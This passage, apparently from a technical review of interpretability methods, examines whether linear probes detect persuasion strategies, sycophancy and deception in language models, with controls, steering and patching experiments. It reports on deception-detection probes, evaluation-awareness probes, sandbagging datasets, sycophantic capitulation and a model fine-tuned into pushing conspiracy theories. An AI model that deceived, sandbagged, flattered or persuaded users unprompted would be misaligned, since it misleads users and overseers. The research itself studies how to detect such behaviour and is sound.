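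Each model wrote its own replies, which weakens the comparison between them because Gemma's probes and Llama's probes were trained on different text. In the published examples, Gemma gives in on the Nile with "You are absolutely right to challenge me!" and on museum curation with "You're right to push back." If Gemma uses the same wording to give in on facts and opinions, a probe could transfer by detecting that wording. This is a serious possibility, because a classifier given only the words did nearly as well as the probes on Gemma's replies. Running both models on the same set of replies would show whether the difference comes from the models or their phrasing.

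### When transfer fails

It is equally unsafe to infer from failed transfer that a model lacks a general representation. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained probes to detect deception in Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on clean data, but their performance collapsed when he changed the style of the text in eight different ways. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) notes that style alone reduced the probes on the largest model to chance.

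Kumar then added varied styles to the training data, and the new probes reached an average AUROC of 0.979 to 0.983 on styles they had not seen. So the activations already contained usable information about deception, but the original probes relied on features that correlated with deception in only one style. Probes had at first appeared more fragile in larger models, but style-varied training worked at both 4 and 27 billion parameters. Kumar attributes the apparent trend to the narrow training data.

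He also rejects the idea that deception is a single direction, because one dimension gave an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80, while probes with five or more recovered the signal. This result presumably concerns a particular direction, such as the leading one in some decomposition of the activations, since an ordinary two-way linear probe uses only one direction and can still separate the clean data. The result is better evidence that deception is spread over several weak features than that no single direction could combine them.

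Ying and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about truth. Probes trained on any of five kinds of truth, from definitions to ethics, worked on the other four. But they scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies and on cases where the user had asked the model to be dishonest, so that a true statement broke the instruction. A probe trained on these dishonest-instruction cases scored 0.28 on ordinary truths, so it usually ranked false statements above true ones. A probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well on each of them. Ying and colleagues argue that general and specific truth directions both exist, and that a probe trained on one dataset picks up a mixture of them.

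If so, removing the specific part of the mixture should improve transfer. Yoo and Skapars (2026) tried this with Llama-3.1-8B in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. Probes restricted to a small, well-chosen set of principal components transferred almost as well as probes trained on the target data. They also had a language model choose the components by reading the examples that activated each one most and least. This closed 78% of the gap between an ordinary probe and the best possible one on a dataset about insider trading, but only 25% on one about deliberate underperformance. The components that the original probes weighted most heavily seemed to reflect surface features of the training data.

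### Whether "credibility appeal" is one direction

The most basic problem for persuasion is that nobody has shown that the strategy probe transfers. Jaipersaud and colleagues compared only its averages with GPT-4.1-Nano's. They scored the outcome probe on individual conversations, so the evidence that it transfers is stronger.

Even a strategy probe that labelled every human message correctly could be using several cues. Credibility appeals in PersuasionForGood include ratings, corporate partners, financial reports and an acquaintance who once worked for the charity. In an office conversation, an employee might instead mention ten years of experience. A probe trained on office appeals could recognise the charity appeals through a shared feature, such as the names of organisations, and rank the charity messages quite differently from a probe trained on those messages.

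The three-way probe separates credibility from emotion along the difference between their two rows of weights, and credibility from logic along the difference between the credibility and logic rows, so it has no single credibility direction. In the worked example at the start, these differences are (1.5, −0.5) and (0.5, 1.5), which are at right angles. Either distinction could transfer to human conversations without the other.

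Researchers could test transfer with the sentences that human coders labelled in PersuasionForGood. They could train one probe on GPT-written appeals and another on half of the human sentences, then compare AUROC and rankings on the other half. Comparing two probes trained on different quarters of the human data would show how much disagreement to expect from sampling alone. Following Baez and colleagues, they could also divide the 779 credibility sentences into those about the charity's record and those about the persuader's own experience, then train a probe on each type and test it on the other. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* examines transfer across appeal types in a circuit inside the model being persuaded.

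The cues a probe relies on matter more for some uses than for others. An analyst can count credibility appeals with a probe that mixes several cues, as long as it is accurate on the conversations in question. But if the analyst reads the twenty highest-scoring messages to learn how persuaders build trust, one probe might rank mostly ratings highest and another mostly personal stories, even if both had the same AUROC.

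## Control comparisons

A strategy probe that works on new conversations may be detecting something correlated with the labels, such as message length or a few typical words, rather than the kind of appeal. To test this, researchers measure how well such a feature predicts the labels by itself. If a classifier given only the length of each message reaches an AUROC of 0.85, a probe's AUROC of 0.88 is weak evidence that the model represents persuasion.

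Belinkov traces how these comparisons developed. Some early studies compared their probes' scores with the score from always choosing the most common label, or with the scores of classifiers trained on simpler word vectors that don't change with context. Others probed randomised versions of the model and found that even random features carry a lot of usable information. A later type of control changes the labels instead of the model.

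### Control tasks and selectivity

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether a successful probe finds a property in the activations or learns the task itself. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech, using 45 labels such as noun and verb. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same in every sentence, so "donate" might always be an adverb and "children" always a verb. ELMo could not have learned these random labels in training, so a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its label.

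Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | ELMo layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | First | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | First | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear | Second | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

The neural network is only 0.1 points better than the linear probe on real parts of speech, but 21.6 points better at memorising random ones, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. The first layer gives slightly higher accuracy than the second, possibly because a probe can identify individual words more easily there, but the second gives higher selectivity. This is a reason to be cautious about choosing a layer by accuracy alone, as Jaipersaud and colleagues did.

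*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same label, so the best possible model for that task only memorises each word's label. The paper proposes comparing the activations with a simplified version of them instead. According to Belinkov, later work found the two approaches almost equivalent.

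A bigger problem for persuasion is that control tasks need the same items to appear in both the training and test sets. Most words in a test set also appear in the training set, but whole messages rarely do. If researchers gave each message a random strategy label, even a probe that memorised every training message would be right only about a third of the time on new ones. Selectivity would then be the probe's ordinary accuracy minus about 33 points, so it would add no information. Belinkov also notes that it is unclear how to apply control tasks to properties of sentences.

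One solution is to attach the random labels to something that recurs, such as position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another, would succeed. Patching succeeded more often with activations from early in the model's written reasoning, so a probe could do well from position alone. One control gave every activation at the same position the same random label. Another shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, which kept each position's success rate but removed any other link between activation and label. All 50 main probes beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.28 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

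The same control would suit strategy probes. Human coders found that credibility appeals were more common near the beginning of the charity conversations, so a probe that detected only the turn number would have some success at predicting them. Shuffling the strategy labels among persuader messages with the same turn number would show how much of a probe's accuracy could come from turn number alone.

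High selectivity rules out memorisation, but other explanations for a probe's accuracy need their own controls. Suppose emotional appeals in a dataset have about 30 words and other appeals about 15. A probe that detects length would do well on the real labels and badly on random ones, so it would be highly selective without detecting emotion. Barez and colleagues therefore go too far when they describe high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property.

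### Classifiers that see only the words

The usual control for wording is a bag-of-words classifier. It represents each message as a list of word counts, typically with less weight on words that occur in most messages (TF-IDF), and classifies the lists with logistic regression. It ignores word order, so it treats "I will donate, not you" and "you will donate, not I" as identical. Tsatsos trained four baselines on the same splits as his probes, using single words, word pairs, short strings of characters, and the number of characters alone.

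Activations add more for some properties than for others. The AUROCs below for toxicity and sentiment come from *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), and those for sycophancy come from Baez and colleagues.

| Property | Words only | Activations |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Sentiment | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| Factual sycophancy, Gemma | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Opinion sycophancy, Gemma | 0.91 | 0.93 |
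| Factual sycophancy, Llama | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Opinion sycophancy, Llama | 0.84 | 0.92 |

Toxic messages contain slurs and other distinctive words, so counting words is nearly enough to detect them. Sentiment depends more on word combinations such as "not bad". Persuasion outcomes probably fall in between, since "sure" and "I would like to donate" are easy to count, but "I would like to donate $0" is a refusal.

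*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) treats a probe as evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that it outperforms both always predicting the most common label and the best text-only classifier. The paper uses the probe's peak score for this comparison, which slightly favours the probe if the peak is the best of many layers on the test data.

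A model computes its activations from the text, so even a large difference doesn't mean that the activations contain anything the text lacks. A good enough text classifier could in principle match any probe. Baez and colleagues write that their probes capture some structure "not recoverable from text alone", but their control shows only that the structure is not recoverable from word counts. A stronger control would use sentence embeddings, vectors that a separate model produces to summarise each message. If a classifier trained on those did as well as the Llama probe, the appeal would be easy to detect from any good summary of the text, and the probe's score would be little evidence about Llama in particular.

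A word classifier's score also depends on the amount of training data. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, the word classifier for toxicity scored 0.84 with 500 labelled examples and 0.90 with about 5,000. With only 100 conversations per class, as in the persuasion study, a word classifier might do badly because it had never seen most of the relevant words. Researchers should train it on the same examples as the probe for a fair comparison, and on a larger set to see how much wording can explain.

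*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) trained a word classifier on synthetic data as a control and tested it on other datasets, where it did significantly worse than the paper's probe. The persuasion study has a similar design and shares two authors with that paper, Krueger and Lubana. It cites the paper as a precedent for its prompting baselines but doesn't report a word baseline.

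### Length, format and speaker role

Length is an easy confound to miss. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) studied probes meant to detect whether a model is being tested. The test prompts had a median length of 248 characters, compared with 113 for ordinary user prompts, so a probe could have distinguished them by length alone. The researchers sorted the prompts into 30 length ranges and drew equal numbers of both kinds from each range, leaving 1,076 prompts of each kind. This controlled for length, but test prompts also have a typical format. When a language model rewrote casual prompts in that format, the probe tended to classify them as tests.

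Researchers can also wrongly attribute a score's performance to length. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) examined a score, taken from parts of a model's attention layers, that was supposed to detect unfair answers. In the original data, length and the fairness label were so closely linked that one predicted the other with an AUROC of at least 0.88. The paper predicted that the score measured length, then collected new answers to separate length from fairness. It rejected the length explanation because the pattern within the separate sets of new answers contradicted it, even though the score had a correlation of −0.76 with length across all of them. Fairness was still hard to isolate, because unfair answers named social groups and fair ones usually didn't.

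A natural first control for persuasion would be the AUROC of word count alone in detecting each strategy. Topic needs a similar check, using conversations on subjects absent from the training data.

The speaker's role can be a confound too. Suppose a probe is trained to detect whether a message contains any persuasion strategy, and is tested on 100 messages from persuaders, 60 of which contain one, and 100 from persuadees, none of which contain one. A probe that detects only whether the speaker is the persuader would rank each strategy message above all 100 persuadee messages and tie it with the other 40 persuader messages. With ties counted as half, its AUROC would be (100 + 20)/140, or 0.86, but it would be only 0.5 on the persuaders' messages alone.

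Role clearly affects the strategy probe in the persuasion study, whose average output rose and fell as the speakers took turns.

### Distance in Augustine's sermons

A simple confound can explain almost all of an impressive result. In *When Models Know More Than They Say*, McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026) probed Llama 3 models for rhetorical parallelism, in which nearby phrases share a structure. One of their examples, from a Latin sermon, pairs "health might be wounded" with "life might die". Given one phrase, the probe had to rank other passages from the same sermon by how parallel they were to it.

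The measure was mean average precision (MAP). If the two correct passages come first and third in a ranking, precision is 1/1 at the first and 2/3 at the third, so the average precision is 0.83. MAP is the mean of the average precisions of all the rankings. These are the results for the smallest model.

| Information used | MAP |
|---|---|
| Similarity of activations | 0.889 |
| Activations, logistic regression | 0.915 |
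| Activations, small neural network | 0.928 |
| Distance in the text | 0.9843 |
| Distance and activations | 0.9845 |

Parallel phrases usually appear close together, so choosing the nearest passages works better than any activation method. Adding activations to distance improves the score by 0.0002, far less than the variation between test folds. McGovern and colleagues conclude that the signal is mainly structural rather than semantic.

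The distance cue matters for the claim that probes outperform prompting. The best probe had a MAP of 0.93, against only 0.17 to 0.18 for the prompted open Llama models. This gap may be weaker evidence than it looks that the models encode knowledge that is missing from their answers. The prompts listed the candidates in random order to remove the distance cue, but activations from neighbouring passages may well resemble each other because of their shared context. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 0.90 and 0.91 with the same kind of prompt, so the parallels can be recognised without knowing the distance, but it is unclear whether Llama does so. Drawing the incorrect passages from the same distances as the correct ones would settle this, because distance would then not help to tell them apart.

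### Shuffled labels and random directions

A null distribution shows what scores to expect when a probe detects no signal. Two common ways to produce one for probes can give very different results.

In the shuffled-label control, researchers randomly reassign the training labels, train a new probe on them, and test it against the real labels. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains that shuffling keeps the number of examples per label but breaks the connection between labels and activations. In the random-direction control, researchers draw a random direction without training a probe, score each example by how far its activation lies along that direction, and calculate the AUROC. Repeating this many times shows how well an arbitrary direction separates the classes.

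Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, had Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B judge whether finished responses were deceptive, and trained linear probes on the models' activations just before each verdict. They then applied the same probe directions to the activations from when the models wrote the responses, averaged over each response.

| | While judging | While writing |
|---|---|---|
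| Probes | 0.92 to 0.96 | 0.66 to 0.69 |
| 95th percentile, shuffled labels | 0.53 to 0.54 | Not reported |
| 95th percentile, random directions | 0.75 to 0.87 | 0.73 (Qwen), 0.82 (GPT-OSS) |

The figures are AUROCs, which in the writing test compare responses to the same question. Scores of 0.66 to 0.69 would look respectable against the chance level of 0.5, but many random directions did as well or better. Asad and colleagues explain that a few components dominated the averaged activations, and the largest tracked response length. Almost any direction will therefore partly measure length, and will partly separate deceptive from honest responses if the two tend to differ in length. This widens the range of scores from random directions.

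The paper also compares pairs of responses that had the same label but came from different prompts. For GPT-OSS, the prompt alone changed the probe's score about as much as the label did. The paper therefore does not claim that the models represent their own deception while writing.

Persuasion probes usually read the last token instead of an average across tokens, so length may matter less to them, but a shuffled-label test alone wouldn't show whether length affects them.

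### Emotional appeals and emotion in general

The label "emotional appeal" combines emotional content with an attempt to persuade, so a probe could score well by detecting only the emotional content. Llama-3.2-3B's activations contain enough information for this. *From Encoding to Generation* (Bollepally, Yamauchi and West, 2026) probed the instruction-tuned version of the model for ten emotions in short descriptions of people's experiences. The best probe was right 63.6% of the time, compared with 54.6% for a word classifier and 10% for guessing. Accuracy was highest around the middle of the model and declined towards the final layers, so layer 26, which the persuasion probes use, is past the peak.

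Models also seem to represent emotion in a fairly general way. *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models* (Maheswaran and Desarkar, 2026) found emotion directions in one dataset and used them to classify examples from others with little loss of accuracy. Anthropic (2026) found representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that track whichever emotion is relevant at each point in a conversation. A strategy probe trained on emotional appeals could easily pick up a similar representation and respond even when the persuadee expresses the emotion. *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) reports that emotion remains detectable after hundreds of tokens, so a mention of dying children might also raise the score of a later message about how to donate.

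To separate emotion from appeal, researchers need messages with each combination.

| | Tries to persuade | Doesn't try to persuade |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional | Millions of Syrian children face daily violence | I just got laid off from my job |
| Unemotional | The charity works in almost 120 countries | Do you mean autopay from my payment checks? |

A probe for emotional appeals should give a high score only to the message about Syria. If it scores the message about the job loss just as highly, it is detecting emotion. The three-way softmax has to assign some appeal even to the question about autopay, so researchers should compare scores across many messages of each type instead of counting labels. They could also train a separate emotion probe and check whether the strategy probe predicts the human "emotion appeal" labels better than the emotion probe does.

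No published result shows whether the 2025 strategy probe detects a specific representation of emotional appeals or emotion in general. Emotion in general seems more likely to me, because it is easy to decode and the probe had few examples from which to learn a finer distinction.

### The controls in the persuasion study

Jaipersaud and colleagues ran several comparisons, mostly for the outcome probe.

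| Control | Reported? |
|---|---|
| Prompting the reader model or GPT-4.1-nano | Yes, for all three kinds of probe |
| Deleting single words | Yes, in a few messages for the outcome probe |
| Leaving out the last turn | Yes, for the outcome probe |
| Separating the speakers' turns | Partly, in plots of the strategy probe |
| Control task or selectivity | No |
| Bag-of-words or sentence-embedding classifier | No |
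| Message length alone | No |
| Shuffled labels or random directions | No |

They also omit the constant-guess baseline for personality and a separate score for the refusals that GPT-4.1 wrote.

Comparing a probe with a prompted model helps someone choose between the methods, but it doesn't show what the probe detects, since both may respond to the word "sure" or to a cheerful tone. Deleting words from messages tests this more directly, although a few messages aren't enough to show how well wording alone would do across the dataset.

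Of the missing controls, the word classifier matters most. It would take minutes to train on the same synthetic conversations as the probes. If it matched the outcome probe's peak in the middle of the human conversations about a charity, the case that the probe reveals how Llama represents persuasion would be much weaker. A control task would probably add little on the charity conversations, because memorising the synthetic training conversations wouldn't help a probe there.

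### The reader-model problem

None of these controls addresses a more basic limitation, which is that Llama only read the conversations and didn't do the persuading. Its activations show what a reader can infer from a transcript, but they don't show how a persuading model plans. No language model did the persuading in PersuasionForGood, except in the refusals that GPT-4.1 added.

Jaipersaud and colleagues call Llama a "proxy" for the model that wrote the synthetic conversations. They respond to this limitation by saying that saved transcripts were convenient and that they expect the probes to be used on live conversations. This is a reasonable defence of the method, since a probe has to work on saved transcripts before anyone would want to deploy it, but it gives less support to the paper's claim to study "LLMs as persuaders", which would require activations from the model doing the persuading.

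If Llama writes a message and then rereads it with exactly the same preceding text, it computes the same activations, apart from rounding. Reading differs from writing when the reader lacks some of the writer's context. A persuading model may have a hidden instruction, such as "make the user feel guilty", or private reasoning about which appeal to try. These affect its activations, but a model that reads only the public transcript has to infer them from the text. Text by another author may also be unlike anything the reading model would have written.

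In experiments by Asad and colleagues, probe directions detected deception well while a model judged a response, but did no better than random directions while it wrote one. The comparison isn't clean, because the probes were trained on a single token in a judging prompt and the writing test used averages over whole responses. Even so, a probe's success while a model judges text is not enough to predict that it will work while the model writes.

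A direct test would make Llama the persuader and secretly instruct it to use a particular appeal. Researchers could apply the strategy probe at the end of the user's message, before Llama writes its reply, and do the same with a second copy of Llama that sees the same conversation without the instruction. If the probe identified the coming appeal more often in the persuader than in the second copy, it would be detecting information about the persuader's instructions that the transcript doesn't contain. To keep the probe from just recognising words in the instruction, the researchers could describe the appeal without naming it, or let the persuader choose one in its private reasoning.

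## Interventions on the model

To test whether a model's replies depend on the difference between, say, emotional and logical appeals, researchers change the model's activations directly, keep everything else the same, and observe what it writes. A strategy probe can't show this dependence, even if it passes every control. Comparing the model's replies to different transcripts can't show it either, because transcripts with different appeals also have different words, which could affect the replies in some other way.

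### Steering, removal and patching

Steering adds a multiple of a direction $d$ to an activation:

$$h' = h + \alpha d.$$

Removal subtracts whatever the activation has along that direction. If $d$ has length 1,

$$h' = h - (h \cdot d)\,d.$$

Researchers can patch a model without first finding a direction. They run it on two inputs, copy some of the activations from one run into the other, and see whether the output changes.

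In the worked example at the start, the activation was (2, 1), and the probe separated credibility from emotion along (1.5, −0.5). Removing that direction leaves (0.5, 1.5). The credibility and emotion scores are then both 1.25 before the biases are added, so the activation no longer favours either label. The comparison between credibility and logic doesn't change, because it uses a perpendicular direction. Subtracting (1.5, −0.5) twice from the original activation gives (−1, 2), which the probe labels emotional with a probability of 97%. These changes in the probe's output follow from arithmetic for any model, so the test of an intervention is whether the model's own output changes.

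For a strategy probe, the tests could look like this.

| Test | Result if the model uses the information | Another reason for a null result |
|---|---|---|
| Steer a persuading model towards emotional appeals | It writes more emotional appeals and fewer of the others | The push was too weak, or at the wrong layer or token |
| Remove the strategy directions while a model reads an appeal | It predicts a different reply from the listener | Other directions carry the same information |
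| Patch activations from an emotional appeal into a run with a logical one | Its prediction moves towards the one for the emotional appeal | The patch missed the layers or tokens that matter |

Positive results can mislead too. A large enough push in any direction can disrupt a model, so researchers need to compare the effect with that of equally large pushes in random directions. A direction may also control something broader than its label. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber (2026) used directions from emotion probes to shift the emotional tone of generated text. Steering towards "emotional appeal" might also change only the tone, rather than the persuasion strategy.

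*Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) reports a related problem in a speech model. A linear probe could separate the emotions, but the steering directions for different high-arousal emotions were almost the same. Steering produced the intended emotion only for the one whose direction was distinct from the others. An experiment on persuasion should therefore count all three appeals in the output, not just the one it tries to increase. Averages can also hide differences between inputs. According to earlier work cited in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), a steering vector may work on some inputs and have no effect or the opposite effect on others.

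### Removing grammar from BERT

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed the grammatical information that probes find in BERT, an early language model, to test whether BERT needs it. Removing one direction is rarely enough, because a new probe can often find the same property along another. They therefore trained a probe, removed its directions, trained another on what was left, and repeated this until no linear probe did much better than always choosing the most common label. Then they measured how often BERT still predicted the right word, compared with 94% before any removal.

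| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76% | 11% | 738 | 7% | 12% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92% | 32% | 264 | 62% | 90% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 94% | 86% | 133 | 83% | 93% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% | 59% | 36 | 94% | 94% |

Part of speech gives the clearest positive result, since removing it did far more damage than removing the same number of random directions. The result for grammatical relations is much harder to interpret, because removing them meant removing 738 of the 768 dimensions of BERT's activations. That destroys nearly everything, whichever directions are removed.

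Elazar and colleagues found that a probe could detect the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, yet removing that information from the model did not hurt its performance. Across the six properties they studied, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the drop in performance after removal, although six is too few to measure a correlation well.

The null result also depends on the task, since BERT could see the word it had to predict. When BERT could not see the word, removing information about phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.5%. Phrase boundaries may therefore matter slightly for guessing a missing word. A strategy probe would also need to be tested on the behaviour that researchers want to explain.

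### Opinions that affect advice

Steering along a direction and removing it can lead to opposite conclusions about that direction. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) asked language models contested questions, such as whether governments should cancel student debt, and made each model choose a side. In separate conversations, a user who leaned towards one side asked for help thinking the question through.

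The researchers trained linear probes on three open models to detect whether the user's side matched the model's. On policy questions, the probe for Ministral 14B was right 88% of the time, against a baseline of 53%, even though Ministral's replies mostly followed the user's view.

They then steered each model away from its own side. On a scale from −4 to 4, where positive scores favour the model's side, the average for Qwen3.8-27B fell from 1.29 to −1.76. Ministral's replies also reversed, but the third model's, Muse Glimmer 30B's, did not. The strongest steering garbled about half of Ministral's replies. Steering at half strength is better evidence for that model, because it moved the replies the same way and left 96% usable. Steering in random directions of the same size didn't reverse the replies.

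By contrast, removing the direction had no effect. Pradhan and colleagues suggest that the models encode the information redundantly. Researchers who tried only removal might have concluded that the models don't use the information.

The paper also had the models argue for the side they had not chosen, and steering barely changed these arguments. It concludes that the models still compute an opinion here but don't use it. This is weak evidence, because the models were already arguing at nearly full strength for the side that steering pushed them towards. Steering them the other way, to see whether the arguments became weaker, would be a better test.

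### How a persuasive passage changes an answer

The most detailed study of persuasion inside language models is *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, by Xiangkun Sun and colleagues. They studied Llama-3 8B, Gemma-3 12B, OLMo-2 7B and Qwen3 4B on 489 factual questions with four options each. For each question, they used nine short passages promoting the same wrong answer, three appealing to logic, three to credibility and three to emotion. In one example, the correct answer is Ferdinand Magellan, and the passage praises Christopher Columbus as a skilled navigator. The control version, called the clean prompt, replaces the passage with a neutral sentence.

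Adding a passage led Gemma to give wrong answers to 34% of the questions it had answered correctly without one, and OLMo to up to 63%. To find where in the model this happens, Sun and colleagues patched one attention head at a time. Each layer has several attention heads, and Llama-3 8B has 1,024 in total. The researchers ran the model on the persuasive prompt, replaced one head's output with its output on the clean prompt, and measured how much the correct option's probability changed.

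In Llama, restoring a single head in layer 17 raised that probability by an average of 47.28 percentage points, compared with 12 for the next most important head. These averages come from 277 cases in which the passage had clearly switched the model to the promoted answer, so they don't describe weaker or unsuccessful persuasion.

A head's attention pattern determines which tokens it takes information from, while a separate set of weights determines what it passes on. Restoring only the pattern in the same Llama head gave 42.10 points, or 89% of the full effect. The other models gave similar results.

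| Model and head | Gain from restoring the full output | Gain from restoring the attention pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 47.28 | 42.10 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 65.72 | 56.87 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 36.42 | 27.05 |
| Qwen3 4B, first head | 28.36 | 19.93 |
| Qwen3 4B, second head | 36.10 | 28.16 |

So these "decision heads" mainly copy the identity of whichever option they attend to. Their outputs form four clusters, one for each option. When persuasion succeeds, the output jumps from the correct option's cluster to the promoted option's, with little sign of a gradual loss of confidence.

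### The routing feature

Sun and colleagues next asked what determines which option gets the attention. A head computes a score for each token by comparing that token's activation with the activation at the end of the prompt. They found that a product of three numbers approximates this score well:

$$\text{score}_j \approx c\,(u_q \cdot r_q)(u_k \cdot r_j).$$

Here $r_q$ is the activation at the end of the prompt, $r_j$ is the activation at token $j$, $u_q$ and $u_k$ are fixed directions, and $c$ is a constant. The first two factors are positive and the same for every option, so the option with the highest $u_k \cdot r_j$, called the option-routing feature, gets the most attention.

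To test it, they removed the feature from the decision heads' inputs and then added it back for one option only, at eight times its usual standard deviation. They did this for each of the four options in turn, so if the change had no effect, the models would choose the boosted option 25% of the time. Llama chose it 56% of the time, Gemma 76%, OLMo 88% and Qwen 90%. Random directions left the rate at about 25%, so the large size of the change doesn't by itself explain the effect.

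The feature's value comes from attention heads in earlier layers. To find them, the researchers replaced the promoted answer's name in the passage with a phrase such as "a person" and compared runs with and without the name. They selected eight heads in each model that attend to the passage and influence the answer. Copying the outputs of all eight from the run without the name into the run with it raised the correct option's probability by 26 to 60 points. Names made up 5.5% of the passage on average but received 29% of the attention that these heads directed from the promoted option's text to the passage.

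Simple name-matching doesn't fully explain these errors. When the researchers replaced names with descriptions, such as "the Father of History" for Herodotus, the passages still caused wrong answers in 21% to 39% of cases, and the same decision heads had the largest effects.

### Probes and a small correction

The study's linear probes use the inputs to the decision heads to distinguish the correct option from the promoted one. They were 81% to 90% accurate on new questions. Most passages name the promoted answer, so the probes may partly detect which option the passage mentions.

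Because the two options were distinguishable, Sun and colleagues could train a small correction to the decision heads. The correction extracts two numbers from each token's activation and uses them to adjust how much attention the token gets, while the rest of the model stays frozen. They also trained versions on only two of the three types of appeal and tested them on the third. The table shows accuracy under persuasion, with gains in percentage points.

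| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gain | Gain on credibility when left out | Gain on emotion when left out | Gain on logic when left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 53.70% | 75.13% | 21.43 | 24.6 | 16.7 | 24.6 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 67.61% | 79.91% | 12.30 | 14.2 | 12.1 | 8.5 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 48.81% | 90.08% | 41.27 | 34.5 | 44.0 | 45.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 52.38% | 75.13% | 22.75 | 21.4 | 23.0 | 19.8 |

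The same training on randomly chosen heads improved accuracy by less than one point. Reversing the correction made the models much easier to persuade and lowered their accuracy by 31 to 42 points.

In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and left-out type of appeal, the gain on the left-out type was not clearly different from the gain on the types used in training. The exception was Llama on emotional appeals, where the gain was 16.7 points, compared with 27.4 for the other two types. One exception among 12 comparisons could easily be chance.

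### One route for three appeals

These results suggest that logical, credibility and emotional appeals can all change a model's answer through the same mechanism. If so, the model could encode the type of appeal well enough for a strategy probe to detect it, even though the model's answer depends only on which option the appeal promotes.

The type of appeal might still affect how strongly it acts on that route. All four models were least accurate under logical appeals. Llama, for example, answered 41% of questions correctly under these, 59% under emotional appeals and 61% under credibility appeals. But the uncertainties are large, and the logical passages may have contained more convincing false claims. Researchers could test whether the type matters by removing the directions that distinguish the three appeals from the activations on the passage. If the models were persuaded just as often,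 and the differences between appeals remained, that would be good evidence that the models don't use the strategy information in this task.

The decision heads also respond to legitimate evidence. In another test, questions were unanswerable until the researchers added a sentence that determined the answer. Copying one head's output from the run with that sentence into the run without it switched Llama to the supported answer in 45% of cases and Gemma in 47%. The heads therefore seem to select options in general, and persuasion seems to work through them.

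The correction preserved 95% to 96% of the models' answers to clean prompts, but those prompts contained no new argument, so a corrected model might also resist good arguments. A drawback was clearer when models had to choose the best of four web pages, one of which contained a hidden instruction to select it. The correction reduced how often they chose that page by 29 to 47 points, but it also changed 18% to 32% of the choices among ordinary pages.

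The study uses only multiple-choice questions, where the model can copy an answer from a list. A model playing someone who is deciding whether to donate to Save the Children has no such list, so it may work quite differently.

### Steering a model towards persuasion

In *Emergent Persuasion* (December 2025), Chang and colleagues tested whether Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, would try to persuade users without being told to. They used 600 claims, ranging from harmless opinions to conspiracy theories. A simulated user doubts each claim, and a language model judges whether Qwen's reply tries to persuade the user to believe it.

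In one study, researchers built a persuasion vector from 36 pairs of examples, each with one example that contained a persuasion attempt and one that did not. The pairs came from the same benchmark used for testing, which should have favoured the vector. The researchers also built vectors for evil, sycophantic and hallucinating personas. Steering the model with any of the four vectors, at single layers or at all layers, did not reliably increase persuasion attempts. The rate rose slightly for some kinds of claim and fell for others.

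Fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights, made the model attempt persuasion more often. After training on about 1,000 truthful arguments for harmless claims, it tried to persuade users of conspiracy theories 59% of the time, up from 23%. The vector didn't produce such an increase, even though one was possible in this test.

The model may still have a direction for persuasion. With only 36 pairs, the vector may have captured differences in topic or tone instead. Steering with the three persona vectors produced the intended personas, but the paper reports no similar check for the persuasion vector. The test also counts only attempts to make the user believe the claim, so a steered model that argued hard against a conspiracy theory would score zero.

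### Steering along a strategy probe

No published study seems to have steered a model along the direction of a strategy probe trained on dialogue. Jaipersaud and colleagues left their reader model's activations unchanged, *How LLMs Are Persuaded* concerns a model being persuaded, and the persuasion vector in *Emergent Persuasion* doesn't distinguish between appeals. The steering experiments on Big Five traits, rhetorical questions and sycophancy use more similar methods but study different subjects.

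The closest experiment, in *From Passive to Persuasive* (Chebrolu, Jaidka and Yeo, 2025), steered Llama-3.1-8B towards emotional support, personal disclosure, counter-offers and politeness. It used a fast approximation of patching to choose where to intervene, then added the difference between average activations on hand-written examples of the behaviour and on neutral text. In emotional conversations, human raters gave single steered replies 3.53 out of 5 overall, against 2.54 for unsteered replies and 2.76 for replies steered at every layer and token. In longer conversations, the differences were not statistically significant. These results suggest that steering can change how a model treats the other speaker, but counter-offers and politeness aren't the three appeals, and a higher quality rating doesn't show that a reply used a particular strategy.

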